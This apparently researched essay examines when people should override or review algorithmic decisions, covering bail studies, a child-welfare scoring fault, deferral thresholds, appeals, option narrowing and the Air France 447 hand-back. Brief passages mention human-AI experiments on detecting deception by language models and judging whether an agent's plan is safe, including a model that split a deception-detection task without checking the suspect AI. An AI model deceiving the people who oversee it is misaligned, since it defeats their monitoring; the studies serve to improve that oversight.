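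Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that their algorithm could cut crime by up to 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42 percent without more crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court. That is the risk New York judges have to predict, as Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour, they concluded that a key problem was judges treating noise as signal, giving weight to facts that do little to predict what a defendant will do.

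These gains come from a simulation in which the algorithm replaces the judges, so they don't show what judges would do with its advice. The average also hides differences between judges. Courthouse News reports a later estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from a defendant's characteristics. Many of the other judges may not make such mistakes.

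### Kentucky's judges go back to their habits

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider advice from a risk assessment in every bail decision. The law professor Megan Stevenson examined the results in more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In the months after the law, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), but more than half of that rise had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. The total share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, presumably because many of those released without bail would otherwise have posted it. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose.

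Stevenson compared all defendants before and after the law, so she didn't need to know what any jailed defendant would have done if released. But this method can't identify which overrides were mistakes, and anything else that changed in Kentucky at the time could affect the comparison.

The recommendations did influence judges. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which Kentucky judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to decide leniently. Albright suggests that this may be partly because the recommendation protects judges, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

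Virginia's risk scores for sentencing had a similar history. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

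Judges can differ widely in how they use an algorithm even when its average effect is modest. The American Constitution Society (2018) noted that some judges follow the recommendations most of the time and others only rarely. Judges who depart from the recommendations might be correcting the tool's mistakes or rejecting good advice.

### The one judge in ten who beats the algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained details the algorithm did not use, such as a fuller description of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and any warning from a court officer about mental illness or threats to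 a witness. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, so the researchers could see most of the information the judges had.

The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. Some of these overrides may reflect only a different tolerance for risk. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will see more misconduct even if she ranks defendants by risk as well as the algorithm does. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared the people each judge released with the people the algorithm would have released if it had released the same share of defendants.

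To estimate how the algorithm's choices would have turned out, they too relied on the near-random assignment of cases. Among defendants below a certain risk score, for example, one judge releases 80 percent, another 90 and another 95, and the misconduct rate of each released group is known. Extending the trend to 100 percent gives an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released. Without some step of this kind, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether the researchers assumed that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well or that all would have misbehaved.

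By this estimate, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm, a rare case of synergy in the field. The results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, so greater concern about one kind of crime is unlikely to explain the weaker judges' results.

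The better judges had much the same demographics, politics and years of experience as the rest, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts it used. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions using only the information available to the algorithm. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so the other information they used must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model's predictions of their decisions, and would have improved by ignoring everything the model left out.

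The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the warnings in the report, which predict more. They also overreacted after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then jailed more low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct, while the better judges showed no such reaction. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' release rate falling by about 12 percentage points.

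In a survey, the weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford. The better judges also relied less on cash bail and more on conditions such as drug treatment or counselling. Part of their advantage might therefore come from helping the people they released rather than from predicting better.

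A court can't simply let the best judges overrule the algorithm and require the others to follow it. The study credibly estimates what share of judges are good, but even with about 600 cases per judge on average, its estimates for individuals are generally too imprecise to show reliably which ones.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by running a trial that randomizes when a judge sees the score. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019. It used the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and nine facts about criminal history. The judge chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which lets the defendant go without paying. In a random half of first hearings, the judge saw the score and the accompanying recommendation.

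*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest published analysis of the trial, covers 1,891 first-arrest cases from the interim data. The researchers also calculated the recommendation in cases where the judge didn't see it, so they could compare how often the judge's decisions matched the recommendation with and without seeing it.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Judge didn't see it | Judge saw it |
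|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

Seeing the recommendation raised judges' agreement with it from 70 to about 75 percent. To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers needed to count two kinds of error. The records show when someone given a signature bond then commits a crime, but they don't show whether someone given cash bail would have behaved well without it.

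Random assignment makes it possible to measure the *change* in errors even though the total remains unknown, because both halves contain about the same share of people who would commit a crime if given a signature bond. Suppose that among 1,000 defendants in each half, judges who see the score order cash bail for 20 more people, and five fewer of those with signature bonds commit a crime. Then the extra bail orders covered, on balance, five people who would have offended and 15 who wouldn't. The score has prevented five errors and caused 15, although nobody knows which defendants they were. As a formula,

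change in errors = change in cash bail orders + 2 × change in signature bonds followed by a crime

In the example, this gives 20 − 10 = 10 more errors. In the actual trial, showing the score did not significantly change the error rate.

Although the score was never used alone, Ben-Michael and colleagues could set limits on how well it would have done. When a judge granted a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail, the outcome is on record. The unknown outcomes that matter are in the third row of the table, where the judge ordered bail and the score would not have, so the researchers worked out the best and worst results these cases allow. Even with that uncertainty, the score alone would have imposed clearly more unnecessary bail than the judges did. The open language model Llama 3, given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judges.

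The claim that decisions based on the score alone would be worse overall than the judges' depends on how much unnecessary bail matters. For new crimes, the judges' decisions are clearly better only if an unnecessary bail order counts at least 1.78 times as heavily as a signature bond followed by a crime. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better.

This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that nine in ten judges did worse than an algorithm, because the two studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people. The Dane County analysis used the score's recommendations as they stood, which were for cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while judges ordered it in about 25 percent. The same score might have done better with a more lenient cut-off.

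The Wisconsin score may also have been a worse predictor. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the trial's final report, shows that defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. In the mid-Atlantic city, the scores predicted misconduct well, which made them harder to outperform.

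The final report found that showing officials the score moved their decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants with the second-highest score for new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the official saw the score and 58 percent when the official didn't. Yet the share of all defendants who committed new crimes was about the same, at 28 percent when the official saw the score and 27 percent when the official didn't. Time in jail and racial disparities didn't change either.

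The predictions were weak, and Griffin and colleagues suspect that bail itself also did little. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave differently because of bail. If so, even perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes, and many of the bail orders counted as "correct" in the error rate prevented nothing.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best field evidence for human discretion comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 by the risk to the children. The staff decided whether to "screen in" a call, meaning send someone to investigate. If the score for the risk that the authorities would have to remove a child from home was 18 or more, the tool displayed a notice that an investigation was mandatory, but a call worker could refuse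 one with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros instead of real figures, so the tool had shown some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

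The tool influenced which calls staff investigated, although they investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after it arrived. Among families whose corrected score would have required an investigation, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. Yet staff often resisted scores that were wrong, as seen in the calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15.

| Displayed score of 11–15 | Calls investigated | Investigated families accepted for services |
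|---|---|---|
| Lower than it should have been | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

If staff had followed the screen, they would have treated both groups alike. Staff also investigated the most serious cases at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the fault had lowered the estimated risk of removal by more than 12 points.

Call workers were less good at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of the families that the screen marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. The rules may explain some of this, since call workers needed permission to dismiss a marked family but not to investigate a low-scoring one. Judges in Maryland erred in the opposite direction, according to a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. When someone had miscalculated the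 recommended sentence, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

Besides seeing the score, the hotline staff had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. The fault affected the figures that went into the score but not the records, so someone who looked could see a history of abuse reports where the tool had counted none. This gave the staff a far better chance than the people in Sele and Chugunova's experiment, who had only the same nine facts as the model. Many of the staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after its introduction would do as well.

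The study avoids the selective labels problem by comparing the staff's decisions with the corrected score instead of with what happened to the children, which limits what it can prove. The decisions were closer to the corrected score than to the faulty one, but the corrected score could also be wrong about a particular child. The rates of acceptance for services provide some independent evidence, though only for families that someone investigated. The corrected scores also drew on a few facts that had changed since the call, such as who the alleged abuser was, and most of the faulty scores were close to the corrected ones. The study is good evidence that people with their own information can protect a system against a technical fault, but it doesn't show that they improve on an algorithm that is working properly.

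### What makes an override useful

*Private information* of the broken-leg kind, which the algorithm lacks, is not enough to make an override useful. The hotline staff used it well, but most of the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic city, who all had it in the same kind of report, did worse for using it. How often someone overrides is not a reliable guide to whether their overrides help. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) in which managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees, but the good and bad bail judges overrode at similar rates. A court could do more by telling its judges which of the additional facts predict misconduct, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

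*Feedback* should help people learn this, although none of these studies varied the feedback people received. Selective labels distort a judge's experience as they do a researcher's data. A judge may hear that a defendant she released has committed a crime, but she can't learn whether a defendant she jailed would have behaved. That pushes a cautious judge towards jailing more people, and the weaker judges' reaction to a single violent case shows how strong this effect can be. Even complete feedback would teach a judge slowly, if 600 cases are too few for a statistician to tell whether a judge is any good. A court would have to pool the records of many judges to learn which kinds of override work.

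The third consideration is the aim of the decision. An algorithm predicts one or two outcomes, and an official may properly care about others. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fair to call an override that raises misconduct a mistake. Sentencing has broader aims. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. As a prediction this is an error, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and a judge can show mercy for that reason while knowing the risk exactly.

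The Allegheny score likewise estimates whether the authorities will remove a child or receive another call, while staff must also consider what the caller has just described and whether someone has recently investigated the family. An override for one of these reasons may be right even if the score is accurate. But people can also cite "other aims" afterwards to excuse bad judgement, and the weaker bail judges' attention to race served no lawful aim. To tell justified overrides from bad ones, an agency has to decide in advance which aims count and have staff record their reason for each override before anyone knows the outcome.

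## How should the work be divided between person and machine?

The judges and call workers who overruled algorithms had to look at every case. An organisation can instead decide in advance how to divide the work between people and algorithms. A bank, for example, could split its loan applications in at least four ways.

| Design | The program | The officer | Works only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task splitting | Verifies identity and income | Judges the applicant's plans | The parts are separable and nobody has to check the program's part |
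| Deferral | Decides the files it is sure about | Decides the rest | The program is less sure when it is more likely to be wrong, and the officer does better on those files |
| Appeal | Decides every file | Reviews refusals that applicants contest | Wronged applicants complain, and a late correction still helps them |
| Narrowed choices | Strikes out poor options | Chooses from what remains | The right option survives and the officer can recognise it |

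### Splitting the task

Deciding whether to admit a traveller to a country involves several smaller decisions: whether the passport is genuine, whether the luggage is in order, and whether anyone is carrying drugs. Electronic gates can check the passport alone while customs officers and sniffer dogs do the rest. In the strict form of this design, the officers can't change the gate's result and may not even see it.

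People are bad at supervising a reliable machine, especially when they have other work to do, so splitting the work between officers and a passport gate helps only if the officers don't also have to monitor the gate. The gate must then be nearly perfect, or at least clearly better than an officer at checking passports, because nobody will catch what it misses. This is easier to achieve when a decision is divided into smaller parts, since a machine is more likely to do a narrow task well than a broad one.

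The pieces also have to be separable, so that doing one well doesn't depend on something noticed only in another. An officer who checks passports may notice that a traveller is sweating and ask for a bag search, but a gate that only compares faces with photographs would miss this. Similarly, if only a bank's program sees the payslips, the loan officer won't know about an odd one that should have raised doubts about the business plan.

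Few researchers have tested giving person and machine the parts of the work each does best. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, only three of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues divided the work this way.

A later attempt had mixed results. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split hard questions into subtasks, nearly nine per question on average. People answered the roughly one-fifth of subtasks on which the model had the lowest confidence, and the model assembled the final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions about facts that people could look up, but fell by 42 on graduate-level science questions. It did not change on tests of whether an AI was behaving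 deceptively. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model made subtasks out of the gardening advice, and none of them involved checking whether the AI giving it was acting suspiciously. The figures are rough because they come from only 191 questions across eight datasets, but the gardening failure is easy to understand, and a human manager could cause the same one by splitting up a job without saying what it was for.

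### Deferral and its threshold

Under *deferral*, the algorithm decides some cases and passes the others to a person. The idea goes back to machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) allowed such a machine to reject a character instead of guessing, and set a penalty for rejections as well as errors. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for deciding what to reject. In the rule's simplest form, every rejection carries the same penalty. If that penalty is a fifth of the penalty for an error, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the machine should answer only if it is more than 80 percent sure.

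A fixed cost is reasonable if a clerk can always read the smudged letter. Loan officers make mistakes, so the cost of referring a file to one has to include them. The bank should refer a file when

machine's chance of error × cost of an error > cost of review + reviewer's chance of error × cost of an error

Suppose a wrong decision costs the bank 100, whether the machine or the reviewer makes it. A review costs 4, and the reviewer errs on 10 percent of referred files. Referring a file then costs 4 + 10 = 14 on average, so the bank should refer a file when the machine's chance of error exceeds 14 percent. If the reviewer never erred, the threshold would be 4 percent.

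The 10 percent has to be the reviewer's error rate on the files the machine refers. Those tend to be difficult files, such as those of applicants with irregular incomes, and people often find them difficult too. If the reviewer errs on 30 percent of them, the threshold rises to 34 percent. A bank that had tested its officers on ordinary files and set the threshold at 14 percent would lose money on every referral where the machine's chance of error was between 14 and 34 percent. If that chance was 20 percent, for example, referring the file would raise the expected cost from 20 to 34.

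Dividing the rule by the cost of an error gives

threshold = reviewer's chance of error + cost of review / cost of an error

With a reviewer who errs on 10 percent of referrals, the threshold is 30 percent if a mistake costs only 20, and 10.4 percent if it costs 1,000. It never falls below 10 percent. However terrible a mistake would be, there is no point in passing the decision to someone more likely to make it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents: two actions with the same chance of failure can need different treatment, because an agent can easily close the wrong file but can't take back an email to the wrong person. (All this assumes that the reviewer has time to read the file. Handing over a moving car is a different problem.)

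Newer systems learn from past cases when to refer a decision to a person. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard method, called *learning to defer*. The training data contain the facts of each past case, the right answer and the answer a human expert gave. One part of the program learns to predict the right answer, and another learns when the expert is more likely than the program to get it right. If an officer judges small shops well and farms poorly, the program can learn to refer the shops to the officer and decide the farms itself, but only if it has the officer's past answers on both.

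An expert's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of cancer-free cases they judged correctly fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. If a reviewer's overall error rate rose by the same 11 points, the threshold of 14 percent would rise to 25 percent by late morning. Mou and colleagues built a program that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and adjusts its referrals accordingly. It outperformed the standard method on three tasks, but the experts were simulated, and a real hospital may wait months to learn whether a radiologist's reading was correct.

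### When confidence does not track errors

The threshold is useful only if the machine's estimated chance of error tends to be higher on the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a program decides 1,000 files and gets 120 wrong. It estimates a 40 percent chance of error on each of 200 files and 5 percent on each of the other 800, and the bank refers the 200 to a reviewer who errs on 10 percent of them. The table compares a program whose estimates are accurate with one whose errors are spread evenly across both groups.

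| | Confidence tracks errors | Confidence is uninformative |
|---|---|---|
| Program's errors among the 200 referred files | 80 | 24 |
| Program's errors among the other 800 | 40 | 96 |
| Reviewer's errors | 20 | 20 |
| Total cost if the program decides everything | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Total cost with referral | 6,800 | 12,400 |

In the second case the bank pays for 200 reviews and is worse off than with no reviewer. Calibration alone doesn't prevent this. A program that reports a 12 percent chance of error on every file is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the bank choose which files to refer.

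Xu and colleagues tried to route each question to whichever side, person or model, was more likely to be right. More than 420 people answered the questions. On the 952 questions used for the test, GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer of the human participants was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best combination reached 69.3 percent, about four more right answers than the model alone, which could easily be chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions, so even perfect routing could gain little. The routing rules tested missed most of that gain because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions where the model was least confident, people working alone were right 28.4 percent of the time and the model 37.7 percent, so referring all of those questions to people would have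 made the results worse.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), an October follow-up by a partly overlapping team, looked for tasks where dividing the work could improve accuracy more. Its 3,957 questions came from areas where both people and AI make many mistakes, such as spotting lies by language models and judging whether an agent's plan is safe. The AI alone was right 65.3 percent of the time and committees of three people 62.5 percent. The committees were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7 percent of questions, so perfectly routing each question to the AI or a committee would have reached 78.0 percent.

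The routing methods did not consistently come near this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two partners. The confidence signals were weak but better than chance. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73 percent of the time for Anthropic's Sonnet and 68 percent for Google's Gemini, where guessing would give 50.

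The 78.0 percent is probably out of reach for any real router. Some of the people's right answers must have been lucky guesses, and on a yes-or-no question even someone tossing a coin will "correct" half of the AI's errors. Both studies also used paid online participants, and specialists might have been right on more of the cases the AI got wrong. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that differences between the person's errors and the AI's will lead to better decisions.

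### A case where deferral worked

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had more success with fact-checking. They paid people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. They first converted the model's raw scores into calibrated probabilities by comparing them with the right answers. Then 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing these probabilities. The results showed how accurate people were at each level of the AI's confidence.

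People did better than the AI only when it put the chance that a statement was true between 33 and 69 percent, so the best design let the AI decide everything outside that range. Under the rule above, the threshold was roughly a one-third chance of error, even without counting the reviewer's time, because people often got the doubtful statements wrong too. A second experiment tested this design.

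| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| AI decides every statement | 73.3% |
| People decide every statement and see the AI's assessment | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its assessment | 74.9% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its assessment | 74.7% |

The gain over the AI alone is small but statistically solid. Dividing the work also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds, when people decided everything, to 20. Showing people the AI's assessment of the doubtful statements made no detectable difference, presumably because an uncertain assessment contains little useful information. People could search the web and this version of GPT-4o couldn't, so they brought the outside information that synergy usually depends on. They correctly judged 62 percent of the statements that the AI rated fifty-fifty.

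Agarwal and other colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about radiologists. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes their finding that a hospital should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help, unless radiologists learn to weigh the AI's predictions properly.

An organisation that wants to cap its error rate can set the threshold for human review by experiment. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which one program drafts an answer and another scores it. Before launch, experts grade a sample of the answers, and their grades determine how high a score must be for an answer to be released without review. Simpler rules, which release an answer after consistently high scores, either broke the 5 percent limit on errors or released at most 1.3 percent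 of the tasks. The score alone was a poor guide to how often experts would reject an answer.

### People only on appeal

In *How AI can learn from the law*, Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023) propose that the machine decide first and that people review a decision only when someone affected by it appeals. This saves experts' time, but the more interesting advantage is that in a broken-leg case, where an unusual fact may justify overriding the program, the person who knows that fact starts the review. For example, a program that ranks patients for a kidney may rightly count distance from the donor, but a reviewer might make an exception for a patient in Hawaii because it is so far from the mainland.

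The weakness of relying on appeals is that few people may make them. Suppose a bank's program refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. If 20 percent of the wrongly refused and 5 percent of the rightly refused appeal, the reviewer gets 65 files, 20 of them wrongful refusals. A reviewer who is right nine times in ten corrects 18 of those 20 and wrongly overturns four or five of the other 45. The bank avoids 935 reviews, but 82 wrongful refusals stand, and even a perfect reviewer would have corrected only two more.

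Cohen and colleagues suggest free "appeal assistants", modelled on public defenders, and perhaps a reward for applicants who win. To discourage hopeless appeals, they suggest a fee or a panel that chooses which cases to hear. These measures conflict, since a fee that deters some of the 45 applicants with a bad case will also deter some of the 20 with a good one. The bank can't tell from the appeals it receives which problem is worse, so it would have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody contested.

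Appeals also have to come while the decision can still be reversed. A bank can grant a wrongly refused loan a week later, but a surgeon can't take back a kidney from another patient. This makes organ allocation, which Cohen and colleagues consider especially suitable, an awkward example. A patient could usefully challenge their place on the waiting list, but a successful appeal would push down someone who is not at the hearing.

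Courts vary how much an appeal judge defers to the first decision, and Cohen and colleagues would likewise vary how much a human reviewer defers to a program. The reviewer would correct only clear errors on questions purely of accuracy, such as whether to flag a spot on an X-ray, but would consider questions of fairness afresh. That can be hard for a reviewer who has already seen the program's answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which people judged legal cases less accurately when they saw an incorrect AI assessment before forming their own view. A reviewer could record an opinion before reading the program's reasons, but would still know what the program decided if only refused applicants appeal. Mixing in some files from accepted applicants would help to hide the decision.

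A central team that reviews many appeals can find faults that are not visible in any single case. Cohen and colleagues mention a hospital program that used the cost of past care as a measure of need, and so recommended less help for Black patients than for equally ill white patients. Reviewing many appeals together might have exposed this bias, but only if the patients had known there was something to appeal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence comparing appeal with other designs.

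New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, planned a different system in 2018. It receives about two million claims a year and accepts around 96 percent of them. The program can accept a simple claim, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, but it can't decline any, and it passes the rest to staff. No one has to contest a machine's refusal, and the program's mistakes cost the insurer money rather than deny an injured person cover. The arrangement suits an organisation that accepts nearly everyone, but it would save much less work at a bank that refuses half its applicants.

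### Letting the machine narrow the options

In the last design, a person makes every decision but chooses from a list that the machine has shortened. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this design on 1,600 people playing a wildfire game. At each step, the player chose which burning square of a map to deal with. An AI scored the options, and the system blocked those that scored too far below the best.

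A single number, the margin, sets how much freedom the player has. With a margin of zero, only the option the AI rates highest remains, and with the largest margin the player can choose anything. Straitouri and colleagues found a good value by trying several margins, discarding the ranges that gave poor scores and searching more finely in the rest. Players using the system scored about 30 percent better than players on their own and just over 2 percent better than the AI. This is synergy, though the gain over the AI was small. The players didn't have to judge when to trust the AI, but they also couldn't choose a blocked square when they had a good reason to, so the design suits decisions in which the machine seldom rules out the best option.

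Shortlists have done less well on questions with one right answer. Shi and colleagues showed raters up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11 percent of raters who picked from the list chose the right one in a test of spotting lies, and 16 percent did in a test of emotional understanding. Random picks would have been right at least a third of the time. Apparently the AI's wrong answers also appealed to people, either in themselves or because of the rationales.

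When people find the right alternative so rarely, even a few wrongly rejected first choices can cancel the gain. Suppose the AI's first choice is right in 80 cases out of 100, another listed answer is right in 15, and the list omits the right answer in five. People who find the right alternative in 16 percent of those 15 cases gain 2.4 correct answers. If they also reject 3 percent of the correct first choices, they lose 2.4, and the shortlist leaves overall accuracy unchanged. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with two suggested answers. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent on the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, but the clear gain came where the model was already right.

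The wildfire players may have done better because they could see the whole map and got a list without arguments. A second-best move may also do little harm in such a game, whereas a second-best answer to a factual question is wrong.

### Keeping the division up to date

Any of these arrangements can become wrong as the program improves, the applicants change, or the reviewers get tired or better at the job. Collins (2018), in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes the business researchers Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson, who advise companies to "keep score" of how human overrides turn out compared with the algorithm's own answers. If the overrides do worse, the first step is to tell the people making them.

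With deferral, the bank must track the program's accuracy on both the files it refers and the files it decides alone. For referred files, the bank should store the answer the program would have given. It should also send a reviewer a random sample of the files the program decides alone, since otherwise nobody will notice if the program starts making mistakes when its confidence is high. A sample of 400 files should reveal a doubling of the error rate from 5 to 10 percent, but in a sample of 100 the extra errors could be due to chance.

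Planted test files show whether reviewers are still paying attention, and they also measure the reviewer's error rate on referrals, which the bank needs to set its threshold. The planted files must be as hard as the real ones. If they are easier, the bank might measure an error rate of 10 percent when the true rate is 30, and it would then set its threshold at 14 percent when it should be 34.

When a better model becomes available, the work should usually be divided differently. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen to their fact-checking system if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller one than before, and it would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. An employer who had to pay the fact-checkers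 would probably stop referring statements to them.

They could calculate this without a new experiment because they already knew how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence. The calculation assumes that people would be as accurate on statements where a much stronger model has low confidence as they were on those where the original model did. That may be too optimistic, because the statements that remain difficult for a stronger model are likely to be harder for people too. In their second experiment, people seemed to find statements slightly easier when the AI had high confidence in its answers. Reviewers who receive only the cases the program leaves undecided also lose practice on ordinary ones, so the random sample of files that the program could have decided alone also serves as training.

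## Should a system hand control back to a person when it fails or is unsure?

*Automatic reversion* is a rule that sends decisions to a person whenever a stated condition occurs, such as a failed sensor or low confidence. It is called a *hand-back* when it applies to a single case or task while the system is running. A loan application can wait until an officer has time to read it, but a plane or a car keeps moving during a hand-back, so the person taking control has to work out what is wrong and act at the same time.

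### Why hand back at all?

The best argument for hand-back is that designers can program responses only to the failures they foresee. A driver can follow a police officer's hand signals around an accident, or cross a verge to avoid a flood, even if nobody thought to program the car for either. But a person who takes over only in unforeseen cases cannot have been trained for them either. Autopilots are now so capable that they tend to fail in unusual combinations of circumstances, which are the hardest to practise for.

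A machine's low confidence can also trigger an alarm that alerts a supervisor whose attention has drifted. But a diagnostic program that is wrong with high confidence will not trigger the alarm.

Handing back control can also put the blame on someone who never had much control, because they took over a machine they didn't understand, too late to change the outcome. Responsibility seems clear in such cases because a known person is in control when things go wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two tests of whether that control is real. The "tracking" test requires the system's behaviour to respond to the person's reasons. The "tracing" test requires that the behaviour can be traced to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A system that runs alone and allows intervention only in an emergency fails the tracking test.

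### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic at night, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, reconstructs the crash from the flight recorders.

The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, and two copilots were in charge. The autopilot was holding the plane level at 35,000 feet in slight turbulence when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

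| Time since disconnection | The plane | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Rolls to the right; the speed on the left display drops from about 275 knots to 60 | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | Climbs | The other says "we've lost the speeds" and starts reading out failure messages |
| About 30 seconds | Nears 37,000 feet; the left display is correct again | The second copilot has asked the first several times to descend; he lowers the nose, but not enough |
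| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously | The pilot flying applies full power and pulls the nose up again |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | Has stalled and is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hits the sea | |

A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The pilot at the controls mostly raised it instead, and the crew never recognised the stall.

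The pilots had to fly the plane and diagnose the fault at the same time. At high altitude the controls need small, gentle movements, but the pilot who was flying, startled and busy correcting the roll, made large ones. His colleague looked for the cause on a screen that didn't show it. The flight computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and quickly replaced one another. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. This autopilot did, with a loud alarm, but the pilots couldn't see why it had failed.

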